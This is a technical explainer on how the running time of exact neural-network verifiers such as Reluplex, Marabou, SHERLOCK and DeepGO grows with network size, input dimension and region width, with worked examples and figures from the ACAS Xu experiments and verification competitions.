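# How the cost of exact neural-network verification grows with network size and input dimension: Reluplex, SHERLOCK and DeepGO

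## What do exact neural-network verifiers compute, and what counts as the size of a problem?

Neural-network verification means proving or refuting a statement about all the outputs a trained network can produce for inputs in a given region. It matters most when the network controls a physical system. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe how its developers replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Tests like these can't cover every case, because a network with continuous inputs accepts infinitely many of them, and passing the tests doesn't show what the network does between the tested points.

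A verifier is a program that checks whether a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given region. Exact verifiers either settle this question, given enough time, or compute the range of the output to within an error that the user chooses. Their computing time can grow very fast with the size of the problem, but "size" can mean several things, and different verifiers slow down for different reasons.

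### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the values in layer i as

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

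where z₀ is the input x, Wᵢ is the table of weights, bᵢ is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. Two common choices for σ are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The last layer often has no activation function. Training has already set the weights when verification starts, so the verifier deals with a function in which only x can change.

Katz and colleagues use a very small network as their running example. It has one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons, with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds the two neurons' values. For x = 0.5, the weighted sums are 0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns them into 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. For x = −2, the sums are −2 and 2, ReLU turns them into 0 and 2, and the output is 2. The network computes the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues say its output always equals its input, which is right for the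 non-negative inputs in their example but wrong for negative ones. With tanh in place of ReLU, the two values cancel and the output is 0 for every x. At x = 0.5, for example, they are about 0.46 and −0.46.

A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. Inputs that turn on exactly the same neurons form a linear region. The absolute-value network has two linear regions, which meet at x = 0.

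*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly larger example, a network whose first hidden layer has three ReLU neurons and two inputs between 0 and 1. The three weighted sums are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. At the input (0, 1) they are 1, −2 and 1, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. Over the whole square of inputs, the first sum is never negative and the second is never positive. Only the third can take both signs, so the third neuron is unstable. Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off combinations, but a verifier needs to consider only two of them for this layer.

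### A query and a range

The simpler form of the verification problem is the yes/no question of whether a given output can reach c or more for some input in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input variable. A "yes" comes with such an input, which anyone can check by running the network once. By convention, the query describes the bad case, so "no" is the desired answer. Reluplex returns SAT for yes and UNSAT for no. The annual competition for verifiers follows the same convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem instance there consists of a network, a specification of what would count as a counterexample, and a time limit.

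Many properties have this form. An image keeps its label i under every allowed change if, for each other label j, no input in the box makes output j at least as large as output i. The difference between outputs i and j is one more weighted sum at the end of the network.

The other form is the output range, the interval between the smallest and largest values that an output takes over the box. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines the task with a tolerance δ. The verifier must return an interval [ℓ, u] that contains every possible output, with u at most δ above the true maximum and ℓ at most δ below the true minimum. For the absolute-value network and x between −1 and 2, the true range is from 0 to 2. Running the network only at the two ends of the box gives 1 and 2, which misses the minimum at x = 0.

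A verifier that only answers yes-or-no queries can still find a range by repeated halving. Suppose rough bounds place the maximum somewhere between 0 and 10. The first query is whether the output can reach 5. If it can, the maximum lies between 5 and 10, and otherwise between 0 and 5. The next query splits the remaining interval at its midpoint, and so on. After k queries the interval has width 10/2ᵏ, so ten queries narrow it to about 0.0098, just within a tolerance of 0.01. The minimum takes another ten if it starts from an equally wide interval, so the whole range takes twenty. A tolerance of 0.001 needs fourteen queries per end instead of ten, so extra precision adds few queries. However, the last few queries will probably be slow, because a threshold just above the true maximum leaves little slack for a quick proof.

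Dutta and colleagues used this kind of halving to compute ranges with Reluplex, stopping at a tolerance of 0.01. The Reluplex time they report for each range is therefore the total for a series of queries.

Conversely, a computed output range can usually settle a query about whether the output can reach c. The output cannot reach c if c is above the upper bound u, and it can if the verifier has found an input whose output is at least c. If c lies between the largest output found and u, a range computed to tolerance δ does not settle the query.

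### What an answer guarantees

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every property it reports as violated is violated. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that computes ranges can instead be exact up to a tolerance, meaning that its output bound lies within a chosen error ε (δ in Dutta and colleagues' notation) of the true one.

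Incomplete bounding methods are sound, but the interval they compute may be too wide. On the absolute-value network with x between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron can take any value from 0 to 1, so a method that treats the neurons separately bounds the output by 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never both positive, but the method cannot rule out an output of 1.5. Adversarial attacks, by contrast, search for a bad input and often find one quickly, but they can only falsify a claim of robustness, never verify it, as Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) point out in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*.

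All these definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. They added checks on the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that these do not guarantee soundness. Rounding is still a problem nine years later. Ladner and colleagues report that in earlier editions of the competition, a fixed tolerance could in principle have made two contradictory answers both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran the network on every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they classified separately those that met the output condition only to within 0.0001. They deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one.

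The other qualification, "given enough time", matters in practice because the competition sets time limits. The limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which would allow, for example, a hundred instances of 3.6 minutes each. A complete verifier that runs out of time returns nothing useful, so growth in computation time shows up in practice as timeouts.

### The sizes of a problem

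An image classifier shows how far apart the different sizes can be. Dutta and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs, followed by hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs. Take one particular image and let 8 of its pixels vary. The other 776 are now constants. In the first layer the weighted sum splits into two parts,

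W₁x + b₁ = W_free x_free + (W_fixed x_fixed + b₁),

and the part in brackets is a list of plain numbers, which the verifier can compute once and use as the new biases. What remains is a network with 8 inputs. On this region it gives exactly the same outputs as the original, and no verifier needs to search through the other 776 dimensions. The free inputs, the coordinates that may vary in the property, are the ones that count.

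| Measure of size | Digit classifier with 8 free pixels |
|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 350 |
| Hidden layers | 3 |
| Weights | 182,300 (27,100 once the constant pixels are folded into the biases) |
| Inputs | 784 |
| Free inputs | 8 |
| Width of the input region | set by the property, for example 0 to 1 for each free pixel |
| Tolerance | set by the user, for example 0.01 |

Published experiments hold most pixels constant. Dutta and colleagues let a block of 5 × 10 pixels vary, which makes 50 free inputs. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, let 8 pixels vary on digit images that they had shrunk to 14 × 14. Their networks had 196 inputs rather than 784, but the difference hardly matters when all but 8 are constant.

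The width of the region is separate from the number of free inputs. If each free pixel can change only slightly, it may be that no ReLU neuron switches. The network is then linear on the whole region, and its maximum is easy to find. As the region widens, more neurons become unstable. One of the competition's benchmarks, contributed by Collins Aerospace, varies the two separately, with robustness properties that perturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%.

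The number of free inputs can also vary widely while the network stays the same. Another benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark's properties range from allowing a change to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values, so the dimension of the search varies by a factor of tens of thousands.

A verification problem can sometimes be restated with fewer inputs but a larger network. In a benchmark from Stony Brook University, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark uses a version with an image-generating network in front of the controller, which replaces the whole image with four free inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the scene. Whether this makes the problem easier depends on the verifier.

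### NP-complete and exponential

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check given the right evidence. A verification query is in NP because the evidence is an input, which can be checked by running the network once. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, so a method that was fast on every instance would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems. People have studied many of these problems for decades without finding such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

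The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, so each step up in size multiplies the work by a constant factor. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Ten neurons give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check one by one.

Adding free inputs can produce the same kind of growth. A grid with 10 values per input has 100 points for two inputs and 100 million for eight.

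NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a verifier may still be quick on many real networks. Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks because it didn't have to check most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

### Three tools and a puzzle

Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, February 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU neurons and answers yes/no queries. SHERLOCK (Dutta and colleagues, September 2017) computes output ranges by alternating a local search with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. DeepGO (Ruan and colleagues, May 2018) runs the network only at chosen inputs and bounds the output between them with a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. It can therefore handle tanh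 as well as ReLU. None of the three was among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition.

Xu and colleagues compared Reluplex, SHERLOCK and DeepGO in 2020. More neurons and layers slowed Reluplex and SHERLOCK considerably, while DeepGO's running time instead grew almost exponentially with the number of inputs. Ruan and colleagues had presented scaling with inputs rather than neurons as an advantage, because a network usually has far more neurons than inputs. Each ACAS Xu network, for instance, has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. The advantage is much less clear when all the pixels of an image may vary than when only 8 may.

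The tools compute the same number, the largest output of a given ReLU network over a given box, so it is odd that different things slow them down. Extra neurons can push one kind of tool past its time limit but barely affect the other kind, which includes DeepGO. DeepGO is instead stopped by extra free inputs.

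## Why does Reluplex slow down as neurons are added?

In Reluplex, each neuron adds variables and an equation to one system of linear constraints, and each ReLU neuron also adds a choice between on and off. Trying every combination of choices would take far too long for a network of useful size, so Katz and colleagues designed the algorithm to postpone these choices and avoid as many as possible. Its running time depends mostly on how many it still has to make.

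### The simplex method

A network's weighted sums are linear equations, and the limits on its inputs and outputs are linear inequalities. The simplex method can decide whether a set of such constraints has a solution. It keeps a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for each variable, and a table of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable (a basic variable) as a weighted sum of others (the non-basic variables).

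The current values always satisfy the equations, but some of them may lie outside their bounds. The method corrects these one at a time, with two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one, by solving an equation for a different variable and substituting the result into all the other equations. The method needs pivots because the equations determine the basic variables, so it can't change those directly.

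When a basic variable is out of bounds, the method looks in its equation for a variable that can move in the direction that helps correct it without leaving its own bounds, and pivots on that variable. If there is none, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT. If every variable is within its bounds, the values are a solution.

ReLU is not linear, so the tableau can't express it. One workaround is to describe each neuron to a general-purpose solver as two alternatives, where the neuron is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs 0. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept such statements because they combine a search over true/false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic. But with n neurons the search may have to go through 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Before 2017,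 dedicated tools had only handled very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Two variables for each ReLU

Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables. The backward-facing variable b holds the weighted sum of the values from the layer before, and the forward-facing variable f holds the value that the next layer receives. In a real network f always equals max(0, b). Reluplex lets the two disagree for a while, just as simplex tolerates values outside their bounds, and it repairs the disagreements as it goes along:

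1. Pivot and update until every variable is within its bounds. If this is impossible, the current case has no solution.
2. Look for a neuron whose f differs from max(0, b). If there is none, return SAT with the current input values.
3. Repair the neuron, either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f. If the variable to change is basic, pivot first. Then go back to step 1, because the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
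4. If the same neuron has already needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with b ≥ 0 (on) and a case with b ≤ 0 (off), and work on each separately.

Katz and colleagues found the threshold of five by experiment. Some threshold is necessary because two repairs could otherwise keep undoing each other forever. The threshold guarantees that the algorithm terminates, since a network has finitely many neurons to split on, and once every neuron is fixed as on or off, only an ordinary simplex problem remains.

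### A query that needs no split

The paper's worked example uses the absolute-value network from the previous section. The query is whether the output y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when the input x lies between 0 and 1. Simplex needs a basic variable for each equation, so the encoding introduces three auxiliary variables,

a₁ = b₁ − x,  a₂ = b₂ + x,  a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂,

and sets both bounds of each to 0, which forces the equations of the network to hold. All values start at 0.

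| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ should be 0 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Repair: set b₁ to f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ should be 0 |
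| Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ should be 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Reluplex returned SAT, with x = 0.5 as the example input. It needed three pivots, one repair and no splits, although four on/off combinations were possible.

The choice of pivots helped. If the first pivot had used f₂ instead of f₁, the repair would have raised b₂ to 0.5. That requires x = −0.5, which is outside the input range, so Reluplex would have had to reverse the repair and try something else. On a large network, failed repairs like this use up the five repairs.

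### Where the time goes

The running time is roughly the number of cases that Reluplex visits multiplied by the work it does in each. Extra neurons increase both.

The work per case grows because the tableau grows. The two-neuron example has three equations and nine variables. An ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs, encoded in the same way, has 305 equations and 915 variables, of which 610 are non-basic. Its tableau therefore holds about 186,000 coefficients, although many are zero at the start. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples that figure. This growth matters because a query on a large network can take millions of pivots, but it is much slower than the growth in the number of cases, which at worst doubles with each added neuron.

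Reluplex keeps the number of cases down mainly by tightening bounds. If the tableau contains the equation z = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …, then z can't be smaller than

(sum of cⱼ × lower bound of zⱼ, over the positive cⱼ) + (sum of cⱼ × upper bound of zⱼ, over the negative cⱼ).

The upper bound works the same way with the roles exchanged. Tightening the bound on one variable often tightens others. Once the lower bound of b or f rises above zero, the neuron must be on, and once the upper bound of b falls below zero, it must be off. Reluplex then no longer needs to split on that neuron.

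In the absolute-value network, this can settle a query without a split. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and we want to know whether the output can reach 1.5, which bounding the neurons separately couldn't rule out. The output is f₁ + f₂, and f₂ is at most 1, so an output of at least 1.5 requires f₁ to be at least 0.5. The first neuron is therefore on, and x is at least 0.5. Then b₂ = −x is at most −0.5, so the second neuron is off and the output equals f₁, which is at most 1. This contradicts the required 1.5, so the query is UNSAT.

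In larger networks, splitting on one neuron can start a chain of this kind. Katz and colleagues often saw that splits on about 10% of the ReLU neurons were enough to eliminate all the others. For 300 neurons, that means about 30 splits along a branch and a worst case of 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 had to be split. The growth is still exponential. If the share stayed at 10% in a network of 600 neurons, a branch would need 60 splits, and the worst case would rise to about a billion billion cases.

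Bound tightening takes time too, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. Reluplex tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots. When it found a contradiction, it could also undo several splits at once. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the fifth split already caused the conflict, Reluplex can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth, because no split below the fifth can lead to a solution.

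### The ACAS Xu experiments

Katz and colleagues used networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu for their 2017 experiments. The system advises an unmanned aircraft on the basis of seven quantities. Five are inputs to each network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The developers allowed five values for the previous advice and nine for the time, which gives 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

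The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer for linear and mixed-integer programs. Each tool had to determine whether one output of a network could reach a given constant. There were eight such queries, on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Seconds per solved query |
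|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 9, and 93 for one query |

According to its logs, Gurobi was quick when it could solve a query without splitting and timed out when it couldn't. So Reluplex's advantage came from how it handled the on/off choices, and Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the queries that didn't need any. However, all eight queries were SAT, so a solver only had to find one suitable input and never had to rule out every case. The encoding probably also put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because it switched constraints on and off with a "very large" constant, which tends to loosen a mixed-integer solver's bounds.

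The second experiment, which tested ten safety properties of the networks, is more informative because most of its answers are proofs. The table gives averages per network, calculated from the paper's totals. "Depth" is the largest number of nested splits, which the paper already averages over the networks.

| Property | Outcome | Seconds per network | Splits per network | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
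| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 9,622 | 37,131 | 47 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | refuted on 35 | 2,355 | 8,129 | 44 |
| | proved on 1 | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | proved on 42 | 670 | 1,240 | 22 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | proved on 42 | 297 | 570 | 21 |
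| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | proved on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | – | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | refuted on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
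| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | proved on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

All 45 networks have the same number of neurons, so neuron count alone can't explain why property 6 took 50 hours and property 4 took five minutes per network. Most of the difference comes from the number of splits. Apart from one row, a split took between 0.23 and 0.54 seconds on average, while the number of splits per network varied by a factor of almost a thousand. The exception is the single proof of property 2, listed as 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, which is at least 40 times as fast per split as any other row and may be a misprint. The averages for property 1 understate its difficulty because they leave out the four networks on which Reluplex timed out.

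The search trees were deep but very uneven. For property 1, 37,000 splits would fill a balanced tree to a depth of about 15, but the deepest branches reached 47 on average, so most branches must have ended early. The 10% remark is only a rough guide to these depths, since 21 or 22 nested splits are about 7% of the neurons and the 69 for property 8 are 23%.

One likely reason some properties needed so many more splits is the size of the input region. Property 1 allows the intruder any angle and any heading, while property 3 limits the angle to 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) on either side and the heading to a range of about 2.4°. In a narrow region, more neurons keep the same state throughout. But region size can't be the whole explanation, because property 5 also has a small region and took far longer than property 3. Part of the difference is that a proof of property 5 has to exclude four possibilities,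 since any of the four other pieces of advice could violate it by scoring lower than "strong right". But even a quarter of the time for property 5 is about seven times the average for property 3.

A third experiment isolates the width of the region. Katz and colleagues took one network and five arbitrary inputs, and asked whether the advice stays the same when each coordinate changes by at most δ. Reluplex proved the property at every δ for three of these inputs. The table gives the times for two of the three:

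| δ | Input 3 (seconds) | Input 5 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 863 | 14,560 |

Every row uses the same network, with 300 neurons and five free inputs. Making the region ten times as wide increased the time for input 5 by a factor of about 2,400. The number of neurons limits how many splits Reluplex could need on a branch, but the number it actually needs depends on the region and the property. Finding a counterexample can also take much less time than proving that none exists. At input 1, Reluplex found one in 24 seconds for δ = 0.05, but needed 609 seconds to prove that there is none for δ = 0.025.

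None of these experiments varied the size of the network. The paper's closest test is of a stronger robustness property, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space. Encoding this property takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. They attribute this limit to both the doubled neuron count and the unrestricted input region, so the result does not measure the separate effect of either.

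Reluplex calculated in floating-point numbers, so rounding errors could invalidate its proofs. After every 5,000 pivots, it measured how far rounding had moved the values from the original equations and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. These checks make serious errors less likely, but as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, they do not guarantee that the results are sound.

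### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou first appeared in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. Marabou 2.0 still searches a tree of on/off cases, but by default it no longer uses the Reluplex repair procedure within each case (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024).

The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. For a neuron with f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, the smaller of f and f − b measures the violation, since it is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a solution. If Marabou has to split, it splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the old procedure in their experiments.

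Two other changes more directly affect how long each case takes. Marabou now gives each neuron an extra variable a = f − b, which can't be negative. It switches the neuron on by lowering the upper bound of a to 0, which forces f and b to be equal. It never adds an equation during the search, so it doesn't have to recompute the tableau from scratch. This cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half. Marabou also calculates new bounds for the whole network, layer by layer, each time it reaches a new case. Reluplex derived its bounds from the equations in the tableau and didn't separately use the order of the layers.

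Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of the tool on 745 queries from four applications, giving each query one processor core and an hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB, partly because the tool no longer stores a copy of the tableau at each split. These gains are large, but they were measured on a fixed set of queries, and a constant speedup does little to offset exponential growth. If each extra neuron doubled the work, a tenfold speedup would make room for only three or four more neurons.

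When Marabou, a descendant of Reluplex, runs on several processors, it can also divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons. The running time of this strategy depends on the number of inputs, and by default Marabou uses it only if the network has at most ten. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, qualifies, but an image classifier with hundreds of pixels does not.

Since then, much of the work on Marabou has concerned proofs that a separate program can check, which Katz and colleagues had already suggested in 2017 as a remedy for rounding errors. Such a proof records the tree of splits. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give a small example with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

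b₁ = i₁ − i₂,  b₂ = 2i₂ + i₃,  output = f₂ − f₁.

To prove that the output can't be −2 or less, the verifier splits only on the first neuron, because b₂ is never negative and the second neuron is therefore always on. If the first neuron is off, the output is 2i₂ + i₃, which is at least 0. If it is on, the output is 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁, which is at least −1. The proof consists of the split and, for each case, a list of multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction, so the checker only has to do the multiplication.

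*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons. *Marabou 2.0* reports proof certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total, or about 13,000 per benchmark on average.

Proofs can also shorten the search. Suppose the verifier reaches a contradiction after switching neuron 3 on, neuron 8 off and neuron 12 on, but the proof does not use neuron 8. Then neurons 3 and 12 can never both be on, regardless of the other neurons. This rule excludes a quarter of all on/off combinations, whereas the original contradiction excluded an eighth. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives algorithms for removing unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs. PICID uses a variant of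 these algorithms to derive such rules, then passes the rules to CaDiCaL, a solver for true/false constraints, which directs the search. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed an independent check. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends the idea to series of related queries, so that Marabou can reuse rules from one query in another. This should suit tasks like finding an output range by repeated halving, where only the threshold changes between queries.

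None of this removes the exponential worst case. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a tutorial from July 2026 (Isac, 2026), still gives the potential size of the search tree as about 2 to the power of the network's size, and presents the tool's other features as ways of pruning it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, from the same month, ran Marabou on handwritten-digit classifiers of different sizes, with 500 queries per network and a limit of 30 minutes per query. The last two columns give the number of queries solved with each of two rules for choosing which neuron to split.

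| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Hidden neurons | Solved with BaBSR | Solved with pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 370 | 405 |
| 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 281 | 298 |
| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 248 | 240 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 183 | 130 |

For the networks with 256 neurons per layer, tripling the number of layers reduced the share of solved queries from 74% to 50% with one rule and from 81% to 48% with the other. The paper's improvement, a more careful choice of the next split, changed the number of solved queries by at most six. Average times are misleading here. With pseudo-impact, they fall from 78 to 43 seconds as the network grows, presumably because the harder queries time out and are excluded from the average.

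The 20-layer network has the fewest neurons of the four, but Marabou solved the fewest queries on it. Its depth is a plausible reason, since errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer and leave more neurons unstable. The size of the allowed pixel changes may also differ across the queries, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty comes from depth.

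## How does SHERLOCK compute output ranges, and what limits it?

SHERLOCK handles the same on/off choices as Reluplex and Marabou, but uses a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). Dutta and colleagues paired the solver with a local search, which quickly finds inputs with a large output but can't prove that no other input gives a larger one. The solver can prove this, but it is the step that needs much more computation as neurons are added.

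### The search loop

To find the largest output over an input region, SHERLOCK goes through these steps:

1. Pick a point in the region and run the network on it. Call the output u₀.
2. Climb from this point to inputs with larger outputs until there is no more progress. Call the output at the end of the climb u.
3. Use a MILP to check whether any input in the region has an output of at least u + δ, where δ is the tolerance.
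4. If there is such an input, go back to step 2 and climb from there. If not, return u + δ as the upper bound.

For the smallest output, SHERLOCK descends instead of climbing.

The climb uses the network's linear regions, within which the gradient of the output is constant. One linear inequality per neuron defines the region around the current input by keeping that neuron's weighted sum on the same side of zero. SHERLOCK can calculate the gradient while running the network, by multiplying the weight matrices after setting the rows of switched-off neurons to zero. A linear program then finds the best point in the region in one step. This point is usually on the region's edge, so SHERLOCK moves it slightly in a random direction to reach a neighbouring region and repeats the process. The climb ends when the gains or the steps become too small, or after a set number of steps.

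The absolute-value network shows why the climb isn't enough. Let x lie between −1 and 2, let δ be 0.1, and start at x = −0.5, where the output is 0.5. In this linear region the output is −x, so the linear program moves to x = −1 and an output of 1. The climb stops there because x can't go any lower and raising it slightly reduces the output. The MILP then finds an input with an output of at least 1.1, for example x = 1.3. In this region the output is x, so the next linear program moves to x = 2. The MILP finds no input with an output of at least 2.1, so SHERLOCK returns 2.1 as the upper bound, which is 0.1 above the true maximum.

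The loop always ends. Every time the MILP finds a new input, the output rises by at least δ, and it can never exceed the true maximum u\*. Dutta and colleagues therefore bound the number of rounds by

⌈(u\* − u₀)/δ⌉,

the gap at the start divided by the tolerance and rounded up. (If the division leaves no remainder, the last, unsuccessful MILP can add one more round.) When the MILP finds nothing, no output reaches u + δ. Since u is the output of an actual input, the true maximum must lie between u and u + δ.

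In the example, the bound is 15 rounds, but two were enough. When δ is small, the bound is much larger than the one for repeated halving. With a starting gap of 10 and a tolerance of 0.001, it allows 10,000 rounds, while halving needs 14 queries. In practice, the climb usually keeps the number of rounds far below the bound. In the 2017 experiments, which used a tolerance of 0.001, the average was between 2 and 24 rounds in every setting, although one network needed 407.

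### Encoding a ReLU neuron in a MILP

A MILP can only contain linear constraints, so each ReLU neuron needs an extra variable t that must be 0 or 1. Write a for the neuron's weighted sum, z for its output and M for a large constant. The constraints are:

- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + Mt
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ M(1 − t)

Setting t to 0 or 1 gives the two sides of the ReLU:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First two constraints | z = a | z is between a and a + M |
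| Last two constraints | z is between 0 and M | z = 0 |
| Together | on: z = a, with a between 0 and M | off: z = 0, with a between −M and 0 |

Together, the two settings allow exactly the pairs where z = max(0, a), provided that a stays between −M and M. If M is too small, the MILP excludes inputs that the real network accepts, and the computed bound may be wrong. The 2017 paper describes M as "a very large constant", but notes that the weights and input limits give quick estimates for it.

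The size of M matters because solvers such as Gurobi, which SHERLOCK uses, first let each binary variable t take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting linear program, called the relaxation, has a maximum at least as large as the true one. For a single neuron, the relaxation allows z to be as large as (a + M)/2, at t = (M − a)/(2M). If a = 0, the correct output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5 for M = 1 and 50 for M = 100.

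Suppose we want to prove that the absolute-value network can't reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The weighted sums are x and −x. With M = 1, the relaxation limits the output to (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which is below 1.5, so the proof is immediate. With M = 10, the same calculation gives a limit of 10, which is too high to prove the claim. The solver then has to go through all four on/off combinations unless it tightens the constraints by other means.

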